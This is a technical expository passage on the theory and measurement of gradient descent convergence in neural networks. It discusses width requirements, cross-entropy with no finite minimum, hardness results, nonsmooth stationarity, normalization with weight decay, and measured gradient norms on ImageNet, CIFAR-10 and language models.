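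*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) requires only the last hidden layer to be wide. If that layer has at least n neurons, its outputs on the n training examples can be linearly independent, and the output weights alone can then fit any labels. A width of n is sufficient if the starting weights are specially chosen, but Nguyen's proof for deep networks requires n³ if they are random. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) also requires a width of n³, apart from logarithmic factors.

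The last column uses n = 1 million, roughly the size of ImageNet. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on network depth or the distance between inputs.

| Result | Setting | Required width | For n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and Gu | Deep ReLU network, SGD | n¹⁷ | 10¹⁰² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep ReLU network, full batch | n⁸ | 10⁴⁸ |
| *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima* | Residual network, smooth activations | n⁴ | 10²⁴ |
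| Nguyen | One wide layer, random start | n³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Nguyen | One wide layer, chosen start | n | 10⁶ |

The widest layers of ResNet-101 have 2,048 channels, too few for these theorems to apply. The widths in the theorems are sufficient but not necessary, so much narrower networks may still converge. The requirements are milder for shallow networks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites one result in which the total number of weights must exceed n², and another, for two-layer networks with logistic loss, in which the width grows only as a power of log n. The second result relies on a property that deep networks lack.

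The theorems also describe an unusual kind of training, in which the weights barely move and the learning rate is typically inversely proportional to the width. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) removes both restrictions and requires only one block near the output to be wider than a multiple of n, but it guarantees convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, which may not be a global minimum.

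A cruder test, independent of these proofs, compares the number of equations to be solved with the number of weights. A classifier with c classes has c outputs per example, so fitting given outputs exactly on n examples means solving n × c equations. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, which makes 500,000 equations, and many networks trained on it have millions of weights. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, gives about 1.3 billion equations, while ResNet-101 has about 45 million weights. With fewer weights than equations, the network's tangent kernel must have a zero eigenvalue, so the argument above fails. The network could still classify every training image correctly, because that only requires the correct class to have the highest score.

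### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum

Classifiers and language models normally train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite output produces.

With one example and one weight, the loss can be f(w) = ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its slope is −1/(1 + eʷ), or about −e⁻ʷ once w is large. Under gradient flow, w then grows at a rate of about e⁻ʷ, so eʷ grows at a rate of about 1. After time t, w is about ln t, and the loss and the gradient norm are both about 1/t.

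Gradient descent with η = 1 behaves nearly the same way. Starting from w = 0, it reaches w ≈ 6.9 and a loss of 0.001 after a thousand steps, and w ≈ 13.8 and a loss of 0.000001 after a million. Every tenfold increase in steps divides the loss by ten and adds 2.3 to the weight. The loss and the gradient converge to zero while the weight goes to infinity.

The decrease is no longer geometric because the PL condition fails. When w is large, ½‖∇f‖² is about ½e⁻²ʷ and the loss is about e⁻ʷ, so μ can be at most ½e⁻ʷ, which shrinks to zero as training proceeds. Karimi and colleagues note that for logistic loss the condition holds only on bounded regions.

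Weight decay restores a finite end point. With a decay strength of λ = 0.0005, the weight stops at about 5.8, where the loss is 0.003 and its gradient is not zero.

### The direction converges, slowly

With many examples, the weights have both a length and a direction, and only the direction determines how a linear classifier sorts its inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this case with linear regression, where gradient descent can reach a finite solution.

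Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study linear classifiers on data that some weight vector classifies perfectly. Moving the weights along that vector improves the score of every example, so the loss has a downward slope at every finite point and no stationary point exists. They prove that under full-batch gradient descent with a small enough constant η, the weights after t steps are

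w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded.

The nearest examples determine the direction because an example with score s contributes about e⁻ˢ to the gradient. An example with a score of 10 has about 7 times the influence of one with a score of 12. If the weights double in length, the scores become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55.

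The error in the direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Suppose ŵ has length 1 and ρ is a perpendicular vector of length 1. The weights are then about 8° from their final direction after a thousand steps, 4° after a million and 2° after a trillion, when the loss is around 10⁻¹².

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent also converges to the maximum-margin direction in linear networks of any depth. Soudry and colleagues report that rescaling the gradient, so that steps do not shrink with the loss, can improve the convergence rate to (ln t)/√t. The limit also depends on the optimization method. In one of their experiments, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. For networks with ReLU activations, their theorem covers only special cases,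 such as training a single layer after the activations have stopped switching on and off.

### Small image datasets

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, using SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

| Epoch | Training loss | Norm of last layer | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 13.6 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
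| 400 | 0.002 | 20.3 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 27.5 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm rose by about 7 over an eightfold increase in training time and by another 7 over a further tenfold increase, which is close to logarithmic growth. The training loss fell much faster than 1/t, so the linear theory describes this network only roughly. The held-out loss rose even though the network made fewer mistakes, because larger weights make it assign higher probability to the wrong answers it still gives.

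A training loss this low also implies a small gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's outputs is at most about 1.4 times the loss. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient with respect to the weights must therefore vanish too, unless the outputs become ever more sensitive to the weights. This agrees with the vanishing gradient that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured on CIFAR-10.

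In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path* (2019), Zhou, Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, using batches of 128 and a constant learning rate. All three reached nearly zero training loss. When they varied the simplest network from 16 to 256 hidden neurons, the small versions levelled off at a non-zero loss, which suggests that reaching nearly zero loss depends on spare capacity.

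They also found that the distance to the final weights decreased from epoch to epoch, and they interpret this as convergence to a global minimum. But a weight that grows as ln t also gets steadily closer to its final value, simply because the run stops. Their measurements show the weight norm still growing slowly after the loss is almost zero. Their theorem assumes a non-empty, bounded set of global minima, which squared loss can have but cross-entropy does not.

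### Why language models are in a different regime

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a language model with 50 million weights separately on two datasets. The first was 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of short stories, or five weights per token. Over 80 epochs, the training loss approached zero. The second was a billion tokens of web text, or twenty tokens per weight, used once. The training loss did not approach zero, and the best Adam run in a similar experiment ended at a loss of about 3.7. The two texts also differ in difficulty, so repetition and dataset size alone do not explain the contrast.

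Liu and colleagues point out that models with billions of weights often train on so much data that no perfect fit may exist. For such models, they propose a weaker PL condition that holds only while the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then makes fast progress down to the threshold, but the loss surface below it can have any shape.

Even a much larger model would not reach zero loss in a single pass. Every batch contains new text, so SGD is in effect minimizing the expected loss on text in general, and text is not fully predictable. Suppose a passage continues with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. The best possible prediction gives each a probability of ½ and has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Even with that prediction, each "yes" still pushes the difference between the two scores up with a gradient of size ½, and each "no" pushes it down by the same amount. The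 average gradient is zero, but the noise has not shrunk, so SGD at a constant learning rate keeps moving the weights.

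## What theory rules out

The strongest convergence guarantees apply only to networks with enough spare capacity to fit all their training data. Without that capacity, finding the minimum may take too long, the gradient may stay large even very close to the minimum, or there may be no minimum that training can reach.

### Worst-case hardness

Finding the weights with the lowest possible loss for a given architecture and training set is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance of this training problem in polynomial time. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) traces such results back to Blum and Rivest, who proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden neurons, step activations and one output. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton,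 2026) surveys later results, including that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron with many inputs. For fully connected ReLU networks with just two inputs and two outputs, training is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution.

Finding the best weights can be hard even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero on some examples and is a linear function of its inputs on the rest. If we knew which examples belonged to each group, this would be a convex quadratic problem, which computers solve quickly. But with m examples and n inputs, the number of possible groupings can grow roughly as mⁿ. Brand and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard complexity assumptions, any algorithm's running time must have an exponent that grows in proportion to n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values each, mⁿ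 has more than 14,000 digits.

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances. The proofs encode combinatorial puzzles as artificial training sets, and an algorithm that fails on those may still succeed on photographs. The difficulty also depends on whether the network can fit its data exactly. If a single ReLU neuron can, finding its weights is easy, because each positive label gives a linear equation and each zero label a linear inequality. The search over groupings is necessary only when some error must remain. The global convergence theorems for very wide networks therefore do not contradict the hardness results, which use networks that are small relative to their data.

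Even a local minimum can be hard to recognize. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) cites a 1987 proof by Murty and Kabadi that checking whether a point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard for polynomials of degree four. For example, x⁴ + y⁴ − 3x²y² has zero gradient and zero Hessian at the origin. Moving away from the origin, it rises along both axes but falls along the line x = y, so the origin is not a minimum. With d weights and a term for every pair of weights, the loss may fall only when one particular subset of the weights moves together, and there are 2ᵈ subsets.

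If the Hessian at a critical point has no zero eigenvalues, the signs of its eigenvalues determine whether the point is a local minimum. The hard cases therefore all have flat directions, in which the eigenvalue is zero. Large networks also have many flat directions, so their critical points may also be hard to check. If a network fits its training data perfectly, however, no further check is necessary, because the loss is zero and cannot go lower.

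These results explain why nobody can guarantee a global minimum for every network. They do not explain the large gradients measured on ImageNet, because gradient descent on a smooth loss can reach a small gradient in a number of steps that does not depend on the number of weights.

### Gradients near a kink

Many networks do not have a smooth loss. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so the gradient of the loss can differ by a fixed amount between two points arbitrarily close together. No finite smoothness constant L then exists. *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona, 2023) points out that the standard theorems do not apply to such networks and can only provide intuition.

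The simplest example is f(x) = |x|, whose slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at the minimum. Starting from x = 0.25 with learning rate η = 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. A shrinking learning rate would make x converge to 0, but the gradient norm would still be 1 at every step unless x landed on 0 exactly.

A network with one ReLU neuron and one weight can behave the same way. If its output is max(0, wx) and its training inputs are 1 and −1, both labeled −1, the average of ½(output − label)² is ¼(|w| + 1)² + ¼. This loss has its minimum at w = 0, where its slope jumps from −½ to ½. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, quotes Laurent and von Brecht's conclusion that local minima of ReLU networks generically lie at such kinks.

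As a ReLU network trained on squared loss comes to fit every example, its errors approach zero, so the gradient vanishes even at a kink. In the one-neuron example, by contrast, the network cannot produce a negative output, so the errors remain and the gradient stays large.

Kumar also compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation of nearly the same shape, in image classifiers of 11 and 19 layers. Without normalization layers, the training loss fell faster with GELU, especially in the deeper network. With normalization, the difference disappeared. The experiment tracked the loss rather than the gradient, but it gives little reason to attribute slow progress in normalized networks to kinks. Many language models use GELU or another smooth activation, so kinks cannot generally explain slow progress in language models either.

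### Clarke and Goldstein stationarity

The gradient does not exist at a kink, so theorists need another definition of a stationary point. The Clarke subdifferential of f at w consists of all limits of the gradient along sequences of points converging to w, and all weighted averages of those limits. Its members are called subgradients. For |x| at 0, the limits are −1 and 1, so the subdifferential is the interval from −1 to 1.

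A point is Clarke stationary if its subdifferential contains zero, and ε-stationary if its subdifferential contains a vector of length at most ε. On a smooth loss the only subgradient is the gradient, so these definitions agree with the usual ones. As in the smooth case, a Clarke stationary point can be a maximum, such as x = 0 for −|x|.

Tian and So cite a theorem that every limit point of SGD with suitably shrinking learning rates is Clarke stationary. The theorem does not bound the number of steps. In *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) prove that no such bound can hold for all losses with kinks, even if the gradients have bounded length and the target is only an ε-stationary point. For every algorithm and every number of steps T, there is a loss on which the algorithm has at most an even chance of visiting an ε-stationary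 point within T steps.

A finite number of measurements cannot locate a corner in a function's graph. Suppose an algorithm has evaluated a function of one weight at 0 and 2, and found the value 1 at both points, with slopes of −1 and 1. The graph may descend to a single corner at 1 and rise again, or it may zigzag, with corners at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 and a slope of −1 or 1 everywhere else. Only the corners are stationary, so testing 1 next would find a stationary point in the first case but not in the second. More evaluations narrow the gaps between tested points, but the same ambiguity remains inside each gap.

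Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, cite a proof that merely getting close to an ε-stationary point can take a number of steps exponential in the number of weights, even for algorithms that make random choices.

Researchers therefore use a weaker target. A point w is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of subgradients, taken at points within distance δ of w, has length at most ε. For |x|, every point within δ of zero qualifies, because the slopes on the two sides average to zero. So gradient descent that alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 has reached a (0.1, ε)-Goldstein stationary point for every ε, although its gradient norm is still 1.

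Zhang and colleagues show that on a smooth loss, Goldstein stationarity implies ordinary stationarity if δ is small enough. A point that is (ε/(3L), ε/3)-stationary has a gradient norm of at most ε. On a loss with kinks, there may be no ε-stationary point within distance δ of a Goldstein-stationary point, because gradients that point in different directions can cancel even if none of them is small.

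### How many gradients a loss with kinks requires

Zhang and colleagues also gave the first algorithms that find Goldstein stationary points in a bounded number of steps. Near a kink, the gradient at the current weights may be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Their algorithms evaluate the gradient at a random point on the line segment between the current weights and a trial step. The average gradient along that segment determines the exact change in loss, so the sampled gradient predicts that change correctly on average. Cutkosky and colleagues used the same idea to reduce the number of noisy gradient evaluations needed to the order of 1/(δε³).

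Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proves that this rate is optimal even if every gradient is exact. With Δ again the initial loss minus f*, and G a bound on the length of the gradient, an algorithm needs in the worst case at least a constant times

ΔG²/(δε³)

gradients. The theorem covers every algorithm, random or not, that starts at zero and changes a weight only after some gradient has had a non-zero entry for it.

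The formula is the number of steps times the number of gradients needed to find each step's direction. A step of length δ down a slope of ε lowers the loss by δε, so Δ/(δε) such steps may be necessary. Each direction may require about G²/ε² gradients, because the shortest weighted average of n perpendicular vectors of length G has length G/√n. Kornowski's hard function has the same structure. Up to constants, it divides the weights into Δ/(δε) blocks of G²/ε² weights each. Each gradient reveals at most one new weight in a block, and the next block stays hidden until the algorithm has found more than 1/32 of the weights in the current one.

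The table gives the optimal rates for non-convex losses, without constants.

| Loss | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ |
| With kinks | δ⁻¹ε⁻³ | δ⁻¹ε⁻³ |

If δ shrinks in proportion to ε, a loss with kinks takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations in the worst case, the same as a smooth loss with noisy gradients. Exact gradients do not improve the worst-case rate for a loss with kinks, so larger batches cannot either.

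However, the constant in Kornowski's proof is only about 10⁻¹⁵, and the construction works only for ε below about G/16,000. The theorem shows how the required run length grows as the target gets stricter, but it gives no realistic estimate of that length. Kornowski also proves a tight rate of ε^(−7/2) for a looser target, which allows gradients from further away but penalizes their distance. Other researchers have used this target to analyse Adam.

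Random sampling is essential to these rates. For deterministic algorithms, Ding and Yuan prove a lower bound on the number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of weights. With G = Δ = 1, δ = ½, ε = ⅛ and 100 weights, the bound exceeds 10²⁶. *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) independently proves a similar bound. Both proofs rely on a deterministic algorithm being predictable. An adversary can give it the same slope at every point it tests, then construct a loss that agrees with those answers but is not stationary at any of the points.

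Full-batch gradient descent is deterministic once its starting weights are fixed, so the bound applies to it. But the adversary designs the loss to defeat one particular algorithm and starting point, and real training data are not chosen that way.

### Testing a ReLU network

Software can compute the gradient norm of a smooth loss by applying the chain rule layer by layer. If the loss has kinks, the chain rule can give a wrong answer. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Standard software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a gradient of 0 at x = 0, although the function has no stationary point.

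Tian and So prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can decide in general whether given weights are even approximately Fréchet stationary. Fréchet stationarity is stricter than Clarke's version. It requires that the loss has no downward slope in any direction, so it excludes the peak of −|x|. The problem is co-NP-hard for a shallow network with convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of a group of values.

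There is a practical test for whether the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer are near a stationary point. An exact test on |x| would detect the minimum only at x = 0, which training almost never reaches exactly. The practical test first looks for neurons whose input on some training example is close to zero, and shifts the weights slightly so that those inputs become exactly zero. It then tests for stationarity at the shifted weights. If the original weights are within a small distance δ of an ε-stationary point, and the training inputs satisfy a certain condition, the test finds a subgradient of length at most ε plus a constant times δ.

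The method does not cover deep networks such as ResNet-101, which has ReLUs and max-pooling. In such networks, a large gradient norm does not prove that the weights are far from a minimum. But ResNet-101 also has normalization layers, which rule out most stationary points when combined with weight decay.

### Normalization and weight decay

Weight decay cannot cancel the gradient of weights that are followed by normalization, and *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* gives a short proof. Let v be a group of such scale-invariant weights, and let u be all the others. Then f(u, cv) = f(u, v) for every c > 0, and differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

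∇ᵥf · v = 0

With weight decay, SGD minimizes F = f + (λ/2)‖w‖², and the dot product of ∇ᵥF with v is

(∇ᵥf + λv) · v = λ‖v‖²

which is positive whenever v is not zero, so ∇ᵥF cannot be zero there. The point v = 0 is not a solution either, because normalization would then divide by zero.

The same argument gives a minimum size for the gradient. Let r be the length of v, and let g be the norm of ∇ᵥf after rescaling v to length 1. Doubling the length of v leaves f unchanged but halves its gradient, so ‖∇ᵥf‖ = g/r. Because the two parts of the gradient of F are perpendicular, their squares add up:

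‖∇ᵥF‖² = g²/r² + λ²r² ≥ 2λg

With λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, the gradient norm of F is at least 0.03, whatever the length of v.

The gradient of F can approach zero only if g does. Suppose v has two components and f = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and the horizontal axis. On the axis, θ and g are zero and weight decay shrinks v, so F approaches its lower limit of 0 but never reaches it. The curvature of f across the axis is 1/r², where r is the length of v, so it grows as v shrinks. Once r is below about √(η/2), or 0.22 for a learning rate η of 0.1, gradient descent is unstable and any small deviation from the axis grows. In real training, the length of such weights tends to settle where this growth balances the decay.

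In practice, normalization layers add a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, to avoid division by zero. This can create stationary points, but *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* notes that they occur only where the signal entering the layer is about as small as the constant. The sharpness there is on the order of the constant's reciprocal, or 100,000. The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point fails to converge to a stationary point with sharpness above 2/η, where η is the step size. Converging to a point with a sharpness of 100,000 would therefore require η to be below 0.00002.

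The decay term λv in the remaining gradient has no effect on the network's output, because it changes only the length of v and the output depends on its direction. The proof also assumes that the decay is part of the loss, so it does not directly cover AdamW.

### Inactive neurons

Random starting weights can make the lowest loss unreachable from the first step. A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer is inactive if the signal entering it is negative for every possible training input. Its output is then always zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. SGD, momentum and Adam all leave the weights unchanged, and the neuron stays inactive for the whole run.

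Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, use this to prove that training ReLU networks with one output usually misses the global minimum in the limit as the number of weights grows. Each network starts from normally distributed weights and trains on squared loss, with any learning rates and batch sizes. The inputs are distinct and lie in a fixed range. The later layers can be much wider than the first hidden layer, but only up to some fixed function of its width. The proof also assumes that the probability that f* is positive approaches one as the networks grow, which means that a perfect fit is almost always impossible.

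Under these assumptions, the probability that the loss stays above f* by some positive margin throughout the run approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper.

The proof for wide networks has two steps. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has some fixed probability of starting inactive, so a wide enough layer almost certainly contains at least three inactive neurons. Do and colleagues then show that the best loss achievable with three inactive neurons is strictly above f*. Roughly, three active ReLU neurons can form a tent function, which is zero outside a short interval, and the network could use it to correct any remaining error on one example without affecting the others.

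The assumption that f* is positive restricts the theorem considerably. A hidden layer with as many neurons as examples can fit any labels, so f* can stay positive as a network widens only if the training set grows too. The theorem therefore applies only when there is too much data for the network to fit, which excludes the case covered by the global convergence theorems for very wide networks, where a perfect fit exists.

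The networks may also have to be enormous before the theorem has a noticeable effect, because the number of inputs stays fixed while the network grows. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 and the starting weights and biases all come from the same normal distribution. With one input, a neuron starts inactive with probability 3/8. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, since the signal must be negative for every combination of pixel values. Stuck neurons are more common than this figure suggests, because a neuron is also stuck if its signal is negative on all the training images, which are only a small fraction of those combinations.

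Do and colleagues emphasize that their result does not mean training fails. The final loss may be very close to f*, and the theorem does not give the size of the gap. In a layer with thousands of neurons, losing three might make almost no difference. They conclude that if SGD succeeds in this setting, it reaches a loss close to the best possible but strictly worse.

Existing proofs that ReLU networks have global minima cover only networks with one hidden layer, so it is not known whether deeper ones have them. The loss might approach f* only as the weights go to infinity, as it does with cross-entropy on separable data. The theorem holds in either case, because it compares the loss with the lowest value the loss can approach. Do and colleagues also cite a proof that Adam does not converge to any point, optimal or not, if its learning rate stays above some positive level.

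## Measured gradients and weights late in training

Researchers cannot predict from theory how large a particular network's gradient will be when its loss levels off, so they have to measure it, using either the full training set or a very large sample of it.

### ImageNet and WikiText-103

Zhang and colleagues presented a ResNet-101 run at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning in which the learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. The gradient norm stayed roughly constant within each 30-epoch stage, and the gradient noise grew over the run. They then tested whether the result came from steps that were too large or too few, from the particular network and dataset, or from errors in estimating the gradient.

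To check the effect of the learning-rate steps, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 90-epoch run at several constant learning rates. The gradient norm did not approach zero at any of them. Smaller rates gave larger gradients, more noise and greater sharpness. The loss was still falling in some of these runs at epoch 90, so they extended the η = 0.01 run to 300 epochs. It made no clear progress after about epoch 50.

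This rules out that a few hundred more epochs would have been enough, but a far longer run could still converge. With batches of 256, 300 epochs are about 1.5 million steps, and the standard guarantee for SGD can require many more. At a constant learning rate, that guarantee only bounds the gradient down to a floor set by the noise, however long the run.

The second network was Transformer-XL, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues used the original training code with four attention layers instead of six. They tried a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.00025 as well as several constant rates, and again the gradient did not vanish.

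Even these norms came from samples, so estimation error was a serious possibility. Random errors add to the squared length of a gradient, which makes an estimate from a sample too large on average. With a few hundred ImageNet images, the estimated norm was 2.68, and more than nine-tenths of its square was noise. The estimates levelled off as the sample grew to about 160,000 images, and the last four were 0.76, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70. If the true gradient were zero, the estimate would have kept falling by about 30% with every doubling of the sample.

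Weight decay cannot explain a gradient norm of 0.7 either. Where the gradient of the loss with weight decay is zero, the gradient of f has norm λ‖w‖. For this to equal 0.7 with λ = 0.0001, a usual value for this kind of network, ‖w‖ would have to be 7,000. The 45 million weights of ResNet-101 would then have a typical size of about 1, but trained weights are normally far smaller.

The measurement can also detect a vanishing gradient. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, where the network fits the training data, the estimated norm went to zero.

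### Four tasks and two training methods

*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) compares AdamW to SGD with momentum on four tasks. Two are image classification with ResNet-18. The other two are language tasks, in which BERT (110 million weights) learns to fill in missing words and GPT-2 (124 million weights) learns to predict the next word.

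For the image tasks, they computed the gradient over the whole training set at the end of every epoch. For the language models, they estimated it from 100,000 examples every 10,000 steps in runs of a million steps.

| Task | Gradient norm during training | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fell with both methods | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| BERT | Fell with AdamW | Between 0.1 and 1 with both |
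| GPT-2 | Hardly fell | Negative with both |
| ImageNet | Rose | No sign of convexity |

The loss kept improving in the ImageNet and GPT-2 runs even though the gradient norm did not fall. Tran and colleagues conclude that a small gradient may be the wrong criterion for judging training methods.

The results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, and spare capacity could explain the difference between these two datasets. It does not explain the difference between the language models. Neither completed a full pass through its training text, so neither could approach zero loss by memorizing a small dataset, yet the gradient fell for BERT. The learning-rate schedule does not explain this difference either, because both models had a short warm-up followed by a linear decay.

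The convexity ratio in the last column tests whether proofs for convex losses could explain the success of training anyway. Tran and colleagues took the final weights of an earlier run, v, as a reference point, and computed

ratio = Σ ∇f(wₜ)·(wₜ − v) / Σ (f(wₜ) − f(v))

where both sums run over the steps t of a new run. For a convex loss whose value at v is below the run's average, the ratio is at least 1. For f(w) = w² with v = 0, for example, it is always 2. If the ratio stays above some K between 0 and 1, the usual convex proof still works, but its bound on the loss is 1/K times as large. For BERT that factor is at most 10. With a negative ratio, the proof fails.

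A negative ratio is weaker evidence against good convergence than it may seem, because it depends on the choice of v. The loss (w² − 1)² has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1. If v = 1 and the current weight is −½, the slope is 1.5 and the ratio there is −4, but gradient descent is still moving toward the minimum at −1. Large networks have many equivalent solutions, and a new run may not move toward the one an earlier run found.

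### What a gradient norm measures

The size of a gradient depends on how the weights are scaled. In the earlier example with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the weights (1, ½) and (10, 1/20) both give a product of ½ and a loss of 0.125, so the two networks compute the same function. The gradient norm is 0.56 for the first pair and 5.0 for the second. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by it leaves the output unchanged.

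Weight decay can also raise the gradient norm late in a run without worsening the fit, because the gradient of a layer followed by normalization grows as its weights shrink. Multiplying each such layer's gradient norm by the length of its weight vector removes this effect. The raw norms of different networks are hardly comparable, so Transformer-XL, with a gradient norm of about 0.3, was not necessarily closer to a stationary point than ResNet-101, with 0.7.

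The gradient norm also does not show how much further the loss could fall. If the loss is f(w) = 500w², the curvature is 1,000, and at w = 0.0007 the gradient is 0.7 although the loss is only 0.00025 above its minimum. If the curvature were 1, the same gradient would mean a loss 0.245 above the minimum. Zhang and colleagues estimated sharpness values in the thousands for ImageNet, though these estimates varied widely. The gradient they measured could therefore lie mostly along steep directions, where the loss can fall only a little, or along flatter ones, where it can fall further.

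Scaling could explain part of a rise or fall in the gradient norm, but it is unlikely to explain a norm that levels off well above zero. If the rescaled gradient of a normalized layer vanished, the raw gradient could stay the same size only if the layer's weights shrank towards zero at the same rate. Gradient noise would normally push the weights away from zero again. The CIFAR-10 run also used a normalized network and weight-dependent norms, and its gradient vanished.

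### Searching for stationary points directly

If a stationary point lies close to the final weights, an algorithm designed to find such points might locate it. One such algorithm minimizes ½‖∇f‖² instead of f, since this quantity is lowest where the gradient is zero. The gradient of ½‖∇f‖² is H∇f, where H is the Hessian, so the search can also stop where H∇f is zero but ∇f is not. At such a point, a small step along the gradient leaves the gradient unchanged to first order.

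*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) calls these points gradient-flat. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to predict where the gradient will reach zero, has the same weakness. If the gradient does not change along its own direction, the method cannot determine from the Hessian how far to step in that direction.

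One of their examples is

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

Along the line y = 0, the slope is x³ − 6x + 9. It is zero only at the minimum, x = −3, but it also has a low point of about 3.3 at x = √2, where the second derivative is zero. A search for small gradients that starts at x = 2, where the slope is 5, can get stuck at √2. The slope is still positive at √2, so gradient descent with small steps passes that point and continues to −3.

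Frye and colleagues then applied a modern version of Newton's method to a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Its training data were 10,000 images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended at likely stationary points, with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰. Another 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58 did neither. Ninety-nine of the searches passed through a point where at least half of the gradient was in directions of almost no curvature.

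A small gradient did not reliably distinguish these outcomes. One search ended at a gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, lower than any reached while training the same network. Frye and colleagues suspect that two earlier studies of minima and saddles in neural networks collected many gradient-flat points by mistake. One of those studies accepted any point with a squared norm below 10⁻⁶.

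The networks were much smaller than those used in practice. Frye and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger networks, whose Hessians have more eigenvalues near zero, but they did not test this. A failed search for a stationary point near the final weights of an ImageNet model would not show that none exists there. Gradient-flat regions also do not explain why ordinary training levels off, since gradient descent keeps moving through them.

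### Weights that keep moving

Other researchers have tracked the weights instead of the gradient. In an early experiment, Lipton (*Stuck in a What?*, 2016) trained a network with about 820,000 weights on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. All runs reached zero error by epoch 100, but the weights kept moving through a flat region of the loss for the remaining 100 epochs. Five copies that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in different orders ended up far apart, at roughly equal distances from one another.

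Lipton suggested that the weights might stop moving at a stationary point on harder datasets, where the network cannot fit every example. Later gradient measurements suggest the opposite, since the gradient vanished on CIFAR-10 but stayed large on ImageNet, the harder dataset. Lipton's runs also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and this other source of noise could have kept the weights moving.

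Kunin and colleagues resumed training five published ImageNet models, three VGG networks and two ResNets. They kept the settings from the end of the original training, with learning rates of 0.00001 for the VGG networks and 0.0001 for the ResNets. Over ten more epochs, or about 50,000 steps, the length of each step stayed nearly constant. The squared distance from the starting weights kept growing, roughly in proportion to a power of the number of steps.

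In an ordinary random walk, c = 1. After 50,000 steps of equal length in unrelated directions, the weights would be about 224 step lengths from where they started. If every step went in the same direction, c would be 2 and the distance would be 50,000 step lengths. For ResNet-18, the fitted exponent increased with the length of the path included in the fit, so a single power law describes the movement only approximately.

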